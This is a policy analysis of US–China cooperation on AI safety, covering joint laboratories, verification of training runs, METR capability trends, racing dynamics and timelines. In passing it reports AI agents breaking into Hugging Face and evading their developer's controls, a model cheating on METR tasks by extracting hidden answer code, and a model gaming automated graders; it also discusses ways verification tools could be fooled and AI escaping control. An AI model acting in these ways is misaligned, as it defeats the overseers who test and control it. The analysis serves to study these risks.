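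The plan would cost an estimated €30–35 billion over three years. The Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank behind it, compares this to a third of the EU's seven-year research fund. But Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025 alone.

This laboratory would do little to bring the United States and China together. Neither is listed as a first member, and one of the laboratory's aims is to make Europe more competitive. It would also add a competitor at the frontier, and adding competitors raised the danger in most versions of the Armstrong model. Its safety research could still help everyone if the laboratory published the results.

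Europe has not built a CERN for AI. Hoos and Irgens, in *The European Commission is playing with words* (February 2026, as dated in CESAER's 2026 *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence*), write that AI scientists have been asking for one for nearly ten years and that the Commission's initiatives fall far short. Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, blames the lack of a detailed plan that fits the interests of companies and countries. The European blueprint supplies much of the detail, but it gives the United States and China no reason to join.

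### China's world AI organisation

China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, according to Gokce's *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (2026). *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026) also lists Brazil and Ethiopia. No G7 or EU country signed (The Business Times, *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*).

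Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives the agreement's stated aim as promoting cooperation and making AI beneficial, safe and fair. In November, China's foreign ministry described the focus more narrowly as practical cooperation and training for developing countries. Official descriptions have not mentioned a budget or a shared computing cluster for safety research.

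Some WAICO members want access to computing power. At the organization's first meeting, in Beijing, an Iranian official called for all countries to have affordable access to it and to AI models, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. That request makes it harder for the United States, which has sanctions on Iran, to join. China's ambassador nevertheless invited the United States shortly before the Shenzhen summit, as UA.News reported in *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*.

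China's legislature approved ratification of the WAICO agreement on 6 November, making China the first country to ratify. WAICO had 38 founding members by 9 November, and Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month. According to the Russian website Klerk.ru, the agreement takes effect on 26 November, though that may only be the date of Russia's own decree. WAICO is still setting itself up, so its grade is "announced". Americans would also hardly see a body that China founded and hosts as a neutral venue.

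### How long CERN and ITER took

ITER, a fusion reactor under construction in France, is a better example than CERN of a project between rivals. Its members are China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Mikhail Gorbachev proposed the project to Ronald Reagan at their Geneva summit in 1985.

| Project | Proposal | Agreement | First operation | Time from proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
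| CERN | December 1949 | July 1953 | August 1957 (first accelerator) | Almost 8 years |
| ITER | November 1985 | November 2006 | 2034, under the 2024 schedule | About 49 years |
| WAICO | July 2025 | July 2026 | Not yet | – |

The *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025) dates CERN's convention to 1 July 1953. The convention took effect the following year, so many accounts give 1954 as the year CERN began.

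According to Bucknall and colleagues, ITER is nine years behind schedule and private fusion companies are on track to overtake it. A shared AI laboratory that tried to build frontier models could fall behind private companies in the same way, but one that only studied safety would not have to compete with them.

Construction caused part of ITER's delay, but the members also took 21 years to agree to build it. Companies can build a data centre in a year or two, and a research group can rent an existing one, so politics would probably take up most of the time in an American-Chinese project.

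### Objections to sharing machines

A joint safety laboratory could accidentally make AI more capable. Bucknall and colleagues cite the research institute that Microsoft set up in China in 1998, where a team introduced deep residual networks in 2015. The design greatly advanced the field, and developers everywhere could use it because the team published it. A safety laboratory with equally good researchers might make a similar discovery, and the side with less computing power might gain most from it.

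Theft is a more immediate worry for companies. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, has the model. No American company would put an unreleased model on a machine that Chinese engineers maintain, and a Chinese company would feel the same about American engineers. Using only open models solves this problem, but researchers would miss any danger that appears only in the most capable closed models.

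Control of the machines is harder to share than their cost, because whoever holds the building can cut the power or copy the disks. A neutral host such as Singapore would help, but Washington would still have some control over a cluster with American chips. Under the November rules on remote access, Chinese researchers might need American permission to use the cluster, and Washington could withdraw that permission. Each side should therefore keep its own copy of the work, as in joint testing.

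### The smallest useful cluster

According to Bucknall and colleagues, a UN advisory body has called for shared AI infrastructure or for better ways to share what already exists. Kimmo Koski, who heads a Finnish supercomputing centre, told Science|Business that expanding existing facilities would be cheaper and better than starting from scratch. His centre would benefit from such an expansion, but ITER's history supports his view.

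A small cluster reserved for safety research could consist of 100 rented AI chips in a neutral country. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, they would cost about $2.6 million a year. That is close to the $2.3 million that the Reagan administration withdrew from the research institute near Vienna.

A cluster of 100 chips can run large open models and test them thoroughly. Its size would limit misuse better than a written promise could, because 100 chips are far too few to train a frontier model. If a frontier training run uses 20,000 chips for 90 days, the cluster would need about 49 years to do the same work.

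The access rules could be short:

- Researchers use only models and data that anyone can download.
- One reviewer from each country reads every experiment before it runs.
- Both countries can see the full log of what the machines did.
- Either country can leave, but it has to give six months' notice.

Such a cluster would suit experiments whose results neither country would trust if the other ran them alone. One example is practising verification, with one team trying to break a rule on the cluster and the other trying to detect the violation.

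### What verification tools could check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) separates several claims that a country might want to check. No single tool covers all of these claims, which include where the computing power is, whether known chips are being used for a large training run, and whether a reported test result is authentic.

**Declaring and inspecting clusters.** Each country lists its large data centres, with the number and type of chips in each. Inspectors compare the list with chip makers' sales records, then visit some sites at random and check serial numbers. If chip makers have sold a country 1,000,000 chips and the country declares 940,000, the country has to explain the other 60,000. Some may have broken, and some may be in a hidden data centre.

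This method depends mostly on people and paperwork, so it needs the least new technology. It shows how much computing power a country has but not what the chips are used for. China also makes its own chips, so American inspectors would need records from Chinese factories. Inspectors might learn how a site protects itself. The computing totals would also show both sides how close the race is, which can encourage them to cut precautions.

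**Replaying part of a training run.** A developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals, along with the data and settings used in between. It immediately gives the verifier a fingerprint of each copy, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Later the verifier picks some intervals at random, repeats the training and checks whether the result matches the next saved copy. The fingerprints stop the developer from fabricating a different training record afterwards.

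If a developer has falsified 10 of a run's 1,000 intervals, a verifier who replays 50 has about a 40% chance of finding at least one of them, and one who replays 200 has about an 89% chance. But replaying 200 intervals takes a fifth of the computing used for the original run, which is very expensive for a frontier model.

Different chips also round numbers slightly differently, so an honest replay may not match exactly, and a cheat could hide small changes within the margin the verifier allows. The verifier needs the weights and training data too. The two sides could do the replay in a sealed room that lets out only "match" or "no match", but they would both have to trust the room. Even a perfect match proves only that the declared run happened as described, and the developer may have trained another model on other chips.

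**Monitoring power and network links.** Thousands of chips training one model have to exchange data constantly, but small groups can answer users' questions separately. A meter on the cables can help distinguish the two uses by recording how much data passes, without reading it. If an agreement allowed a site to serve users but not to train large models, engineers could also connect the groups only by slow links. Power use is a weaker signal. It usually rises and falls with users' daily habits when a site serves the public and stays steadier during training.

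Ordinary meters can measure both. Interpreting the readings is harder because an operator can run pointless calculations to disguise the pattern. Some newer training methods also have a model generate huge numbers of answers and learn from them, which looks much like serving users. The readings could also reveal when a company is training and how many customers it has. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that AI companies presumably already model their workloads to use hardware efficiently, so they may have much of the skill this method requires.

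| Method | What it can show | What it misses | What it may reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring and inspecting clusters | Number and location of declared chips | What the chips do; hidden sites | Site security, total computing power | Could start with little new technology |
| Replaying part of a training run | Whether a declared run matches its records | Other training runs | Weights and data, unless the replay is sealed | Needs trials on large models |
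| Monitoring power and network links | Signs of large-scale training | The purpose of the training | Number of customers, timing of training | Meters exist; telling training from normal use is uncertain |

Bucknall and colleagues call methods for verifying the use of AI chips "nascent". They add that these methods must withstand physical tampering or be combined with other checks, such as inspecting some chip shipments. Mathematical proof that a model will behave safely would be more reassuring, but they consider current proof methods inadequate for language models.

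*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes combining up to six layers of verification, so that a violator who evades one layer still has to evade the others. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, together they would have an 87.5% chance. The gain is much smaller if the methods share a weakness, such as reliance on the same software.

Some verification layers rely on people rather than devices. A whistleblower programme would need little preparation, and an engineer who knows about a secret training run could expose it even if every device failed. But both governments punish people who pass secrets to a foreign power, so an agreement would have to protect those who report violations.

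### Why rivals may need to build the tools together

Chinese officials would worry that a sealed American-made meter in their data centres sends secrets to Washington, while American officials would worry that a Chinese-made one reports whatever Beijing wants. Bucknall and colleagues think joint development would make both sides more likely to trust the result and use it. They suggest cooperating from the lowest possible level of the technology, since reliable software can give false readings on a chip that has been tampered with. Joint design also helps the tools work with each country's equipment.

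Each side could install its own device instead, as Soviet engineers did when they put their recorder beside an American one in California. But that recorder only measured ground motion. A foreign device on a data centre's network might be used to steal a model or shut the site down, so the owner would want to know exactly how it works.

Publishing a verification tool's design and paying outsiders large rewards for finding flaws makes it harder for a partner to hide a backdoor in the tool. But an intelligence agency that finds a flaw may value it more than the reward, and a published design doesn't prove that the installed device follows it.

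Software is easier to check than hardware. Each country can build the program from the published code and compare its fingerprint with that of the program in the device.

To check hardware, the inspecting side could buy 20 devices, take apart 10 chosen at random, and install the rest. If someone had tampered with five of the 20, the chance that all five escaped inspection would be under 2%, but a single tampered device would escape half the time. The engineers would also have to recognise the tampering. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes this kind of work as computer security, so a joint team would need people who break into systems for a living, as well as AI researchers.

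So far, American and Chinese scientists have mostly just agreed that the work is needed. Scientists at the Venice meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety called for research on verification, but that is far from having a tool that both sides have tried to defeat. Even agreeing on definitions takes work. The first version of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) combined research proposals that defined terms differently. A verification tool needs exact definitions. For example, if two countries limit "large training runs", they have to decide whether a run that stops for a week and then continues counts as one run or two.

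### Starting before there is an agreement

Verification research can be useful even before either government has accepted a limit to verify. The seismologists in Geneva worked for 20 years before there was a complete test ban, and negotiators then had a method ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* makes a similar case for starting now, so that future policymakers do not have to rely on a few untried options.

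Some checks also can't be added later. If a developer deletes the intermediate copies of a model, nobody can replay its training. Chips that leave the factory without security features may run for years without them. A government that might want an agreement in 2029 therefore has reason to decide now what companies should record and what chip makers should build into their chips.

The research is useful even if no agreement follows. Bucknall and colleagues say audits whose results others can verify could build trust in what a country reports about its own AI systems. A government could use the same tools to check whether its own companies keep their promises, such as the pledges in the White House accord.

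A government might promise verification research to avoid accepting any limit, or treat an untested tool as proof of compliance. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, somewhat faster detection can even worsen a race between firms with moderate trust. These are mainly reasons to test the tools thoroughly before relying on them. A more serious worry is that a very capable AI system might later find flaws that human testers missed. Teams could use AI systems to attack the tools during development, but that would only show that the tools withstand the systems available at the time.

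A sensible first joint project would be to check that the model a company tested is the one it released. The evaluator records the fingerprints of the model's files during the safety test, and anyone who downloads an open model can compare them. Many Chinese companies release open models, so their testers could start without giving Americans access to a data centre. Compressed versions of a model would have different fingerprints, so the company would have to list and test each one. Closed models are harder to check, because the company would also have to prove which files its servers are running.

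## Judging whether there is enough time

Testers could start comparing released models with their fingerprints within weeks, but the seismologists in Geneva needed more than 18 years to get a worldwide monitoring network running. Whether an arrangement is ready soon enough depends on how long it takes to build and how quickly AI systems improve in the meantime.

### How long arrangements take

The grade in each row is the highest that the arrangement has reached.

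| Arrangement | Decision | First use | Build time | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First American seismic station in Kazakhstan | May 1986 | July 1986 | About 6 weeks | Operating |
| US-Soviet hotline | June 1963 | August 1963 | 71 days | Tested |
| US-China AI dialogue | May 2026 | September 2026 | About 18 weeks | Announced |
| Joint AI testing by allied institutes | May 2024 | October 2024 | About 5 months | Operating |
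| Joint Verification Experiment | December 1987 | August 1988 | About 8 months | Operating |
| Stations around the Nevada test site | May 1986 | Early 1988 | About 20 months | Operating |
| CERN | December 1949 | August 1957 | Almost 8 years | Operating |
| Worldwide seismic monitoring | July 1976 | January 1995 | More than 18 years | Operating |
| US-China incident channel | September 2026 | No public sign of use | More than 10 weeks so far | Announced |
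| China's world AI organisation | July 2025 | Not yet | More than 16 months so far | Announced |

The short times understate how long the work took because they are counted from a late starting point. Almost eight months passed between the missile crisis and the signing of the hotline agreement. The allied institutes began with existing tests, much as the team in Kazakhstan had used established methods.

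The need for domestic rules could also delay the incident channel. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks both governments must first require large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and probably assign technical staff. If he is right that domestic rules must come first, how long the channel takes depends on Congress, where reporting bills have stalled. Xiao suggests a quicker start, in which the relevant agencies name emergency contact points and later develop them into a fuller crisis channel.

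### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure of the pace of AI is METR's time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task an AI agent completes at a given success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need. METR times skilled people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve to show how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If an agent completes nearly all the tasks that take people ten minutes, half of those that take two hours and almost none that take two days, its 50% horizon is two hours. This is true even if the agent finishes a two-hour task in 20 minutes.

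METR's January 2026 table lists GPT-4, released in March 2023, with a 50% time horizon of 3.5 minutes. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026. The horizon therefore grew at least 274-fold in about three years, doubling roughly every four and a half months.

Published doubling times depend on the period they cover. METR's original estimate was seven months, and its January update gave 89 days for the period since 2024. In mid-2026, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* both gave about four months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January update, estimated growth at ten times a year and forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

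These figures have become less reliable as models have improved. In January, METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks to 228, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. By 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. In March, METR (2026) had also corrected a modelling mistake, cutting recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts. The full title of the newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

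Measurements of real work give much shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a METR-style curve to these figures gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The fit is crude because it has only two points for each month, but it suggests that the horizon was doubling about every five months, from a level far below 16 hours.

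One reason for the gap, according to METR, is that its tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas agents do worse on messier work. Naam gives the gap more weight in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He finds that the horizon at 80% success on OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. An employer who wants an agent to work unsupervised would care more about the 80% figure than the 50% one.

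### Comparing the clocks

If horizons double every *d* months, they grow by a factor of 2 to the power *T/d* over a build time of *T* months. With a doubling time of four months, horizons double twice during an eight-month build, growing by a factor of 4.

| Build time or gap | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 18 weeks | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
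| 8 months | 6.7 | 4 | 2.2 |
| 20 months | 115 | 32 | 7.2 |
| 28 months | about 760 | 128 | 16 |

The last row is the gap between official US-China exchanges on AI, from Geneva in May 2024 to the Manhattan meeting of 20 September 2026. The formula isn't useful for much longer periods. Over the time it took to build CERN, doubling every four months would multiply task length by about 8 million, and no one knows what a task that long would be.

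The pace may also have increased since those doubling times came out. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. If growth in time horizons sped up by the same factor, they would grow about 14-fold during an eight-month build instead of 4-fold. That is speculative, because the four-month estimates may already include part of the acceleration.

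The acceleration may also be narrower than the totals suggest. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures that focus on programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and companies have concentrated their training.

Arrangements also go out of date at different rates. A hotline works just as well after horizons have quadrupled, because the duty officers and their codes are the same. A set of test tasks may become outdated much sooner. METR released its enlarged set at the end of January, and a model had reached the set's limit by early May, about 14 weeks later. If American and Chinese laboratories spent eight months agreeing on tasks for today's models, the tasks would probably be too easy by the time anyone ran them. The laboratories would do better to agree on how to write and grade new tasks.

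### Longer tasks, danger and racing

A model's danger depends on what it tries to do, who can use it and which safeguards surround it, as well as on its time horizon. A model with a 20-hour horizon that works on a sealed network may endanger fewer people than a two-hour model that anyone can download and use to attack a hospital. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low. It also thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

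A longer horizon also doesn't necessarily mean a fiercer race. If American and Chinese models both improve fourfold, the relative gap between them stays the same. In theoretical models of racing, whether competitors cut safety depends on the size of the lead, how bad losing would be, and what they expect of each other. Fast progress can affect all of these, for instance by convincing a government that a three-month lead will be decisive. To find out whether that is happening, one has to look at how the competitors behave.

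### Signs that the race is intensifying

Anthropic's policy of February 2026 dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is a clear example of racing dynamics, since the promise now depends on how close competitors are. Despite the weaker pledge, Anthropic did pause some work later that year.

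**Spending.** Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend about $725 billion on infrastructure in 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. This is weaker evidence of racing, because companies also build data centres to meet customer demand. But a company that has borrowed heavily to build them has a stronger reason to release its next model on time.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is reasonable to a degree, since spreading the methods could speed up everyone. But the redactions mean outsiders have to take the result largely on trust. Mother Jones' *The AI safety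 community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that critics already doubted METR's independence, because its access depends on the company's cooperation.

Secrecy also hides how fast AI is advancing. METR's estimate includes unreleased Anthropic models whose training runs ended between July and October. The commentator Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had hardly sped up since Mythos. If the Chinese government relies on public models, it may underestimate how fast an American company is moving, or assume the worst because it can't tell.

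AI research is speeding up, but companies have not automated it, and people still direct the work. METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to the company's own AI models, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Employees using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, but that estimate comes from informal polls and interviews, and overall progress sped up far less. At OpenAI, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

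**New restrictions between governments.** The United States tightened its chip rules on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. A new round of controls every few months would be a sign that the race is intensifying, and outsiders could easily count the rounds.

The most direct sign would be how many weeks each company spends testing a finished model before release, and whether that number falls after a rival's launch. Companies could publish that number without revealing how their models work.

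### Pauses, proposals and refusals

Some events of 2026 point the other way. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. In late September, OpenAI paused more training after another agent evaded its controls, and it cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports.

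These pauses show that companies will accept a delay when something has visibly gone wrong, but they were short. If horizons double every four months, they grow by about 8% in two weeks. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reports that after strengthening their safeguards, the companies largely restarted the training they had stopped in the summer. By late November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks the new model is good at getting high scores from automated graders but misses what the user wanted, so the fixes may have been fairly superficial.

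OpenAI also says that the time its researchers recorded on safety and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) rose by 77% between January and September. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much the company's other research grew.

More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support international efforts to deliberately slow automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which did not specify how to do this. Amodei's September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", asked for an extra year or two. That would be a lot of time for the arrangements in the first table. The Joint Verification Experiment took less than a year, and two years would cover the Nevada stations as well, even with the visa refusals. But if time horizons double every four months, they grow 8-fold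 in one year and 64-fold in two, so a company that slowed down alone would fall far behind.

Political leaders have mostly refused a slowdown. On 8 September, Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Indian Express lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI as supporters of Amodei's call, and Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang as opponents. The Chinese experts who spoke in Hong Kong in December also rejected a slowdown.

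Bessent's refusal rests on a prediction about China, so evidence about China could in principle change it. The Center for American Progress makes this point but admits that he might refuse anyway. It also describes a post by Chinese state television that set two conditions for talks: the two countries should separate real security threats from technological competition, and any American rules should bind American companies equally. Neither condition rules out pacing, and Washington could partly meet the second on its own.

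The think tank proposed five results for the September talks:

- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat"
- a working group on pacing, with a date for its first meeting
- a joint declaration in favour of publishing research on alignment and control
- a statement by both presidents about losing control of AI

The governments agreed to the first on paper. They also promised another exchange in November, which resembles part of the third, but they have not publicly committed to discussing pacing there. There is no public sign of the other three.

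### Build early, or after a shock?

One argument for building dialogue and shared research early is that countries accept fair rules more readily when they don't know whom the rules will favour. At present neither rival knows who will lead when AI becomes much more powerful. As that moment approaches, one of them will find out that it is ahead and lose interest in limits, so they should agree now.

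The second step is the weak one, because governments may be uncertain and still each expect to win. Chris McGuire, a former US national security official quoted by VOA, says that the United States has the advantage but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A country that expects to stay ahead and a rival that expects to overtake it can both think a limit would stop them from winning. McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most that the relationship allows.

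The argument also matters least for the agreements that are easiest to reach early. The two governments can set up an incident channel even if they know who will win, because it doesn't favour whoever is ahead. Uncertainty about the winner matters much more for limits on development, which neither government can yet verify.

The opposing argument is that rivals should wait for a shock, because governments rarely spend political effort on a danger they have not seen. A serious accident would show both governments the same danger, and they would then quickly agree on things that now seem impossible. The Washington–Moscow hotline followed the Cuban missile crisis, and Bessent proposed an AI incident channel about ten weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face.

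The case for waiting assumes that both sides would draw the same lesson from an accident. After the aircraft collision near Hainan in 2001 and the balloon incident in 2023, Washington and Beijing argued about blame, and Chinese officials did not take American calls. An AI accident that starts in one country and damages only the other could easily lead to the same response. The case for waiting also assumes that the accident will be small enough to leave time for repairs, which may not be true if AI systems that design their successors escape human control.

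Shocks make governments act, and a proposal that is ready beforehand will move faster. Officials could prepare an incident form and a test message now, even though ministers may not take an interest in either until something goes wrong.

A third position is to build only arrangements that can be set up quickly. These come into use before AI has changed much, and they need little money or trust. Slower ones may arrive after the step they were meant to influence, and their design may be out of date by then. On this view, officials should give their limited attention to the quick ones.

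That is good advice for government talks and incident notices but poor advice for verification, where the slow work has to start first, as it did with seismic monitoring. A small research team also needs very little of a minister's attention, so it doesn't take that attention away from the contact points.

### Fast and slow forecasts

How much of this work will be ready in time depends on whose forecast is right. Daniel Kokotajlo heads the AI Futures Project and was lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over its own development. In November he wrote that an "intelligence explosion", very fast progress driven by AI that improves AI, would apparently happen in 2027 after all. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months. *Mother Jones*, which quotes both, reports that even most people in AI safety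 think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for when was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting contests.

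These forecasts are partly about different things. Kokotajlo's forecast is about the automation of AI research, while the institute asked about AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Someone could expect the first in 2028 and the second much later. The survey took place before METR's report on Anthropic, and the institute says that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

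Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether faster AI research leads to still faster research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides this process into three steps: better AI does more research work, more work produces more progress, and that progress produces better AI. He thinks METR's report is strong evidence for the first step and for AI soon automating its own research, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion. The second step may be weaker because both human and AI researchers need computing power for their experiments. METR saw no significant bottlenecks ahead, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that would let others check this.

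The table uses the end of 2027 as the fast deadline and 2047 as the slow one, and assumes that work starts now. The build times come from the closest precedents, where there are any. The entries for minimum testing and verification are guesses.

| Arrangement | Likely build time | Ready by the end of 2027? | Ready by 2047? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named contacts and a text link for incidents | Weeks to a few months | Yes | Yes |
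| Monthly calls between technical deputies | Weeks to a few months | Yes | Yes |
| Practice tests on open models | About 5 months | Yes, if both laboratories get permission soon | Yes |
| Agreed minimum testing | A year or more | Doubtful | Yes |
| Tools to verify training runs | Several years | Early versions at most | Yes |
| Shared laboratory on CERN's scale | About 8 years | No | Yes, in the mid-2030s |
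| Joint project as slow as ITER | About 49 years | No | No |

The first three rows make sense under either forecast, so officials can start on them without settling the argument about timelines. The forecast matters far more for a shared laboratory. If Kokotajlo is right, years of negotiation over its site and budget would take up diplomats' time and produce nothing before the danger arrives. If the institute's panel is right, refusing to start would waste two decades in which the two countries could have built it.

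Trump and Xi expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. They could name the two contact points there and set a date for the first test message. The Straits Times reports that their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. If it lapses before they take those steps, Bessent and He will have to deal with a tariff dispute first.
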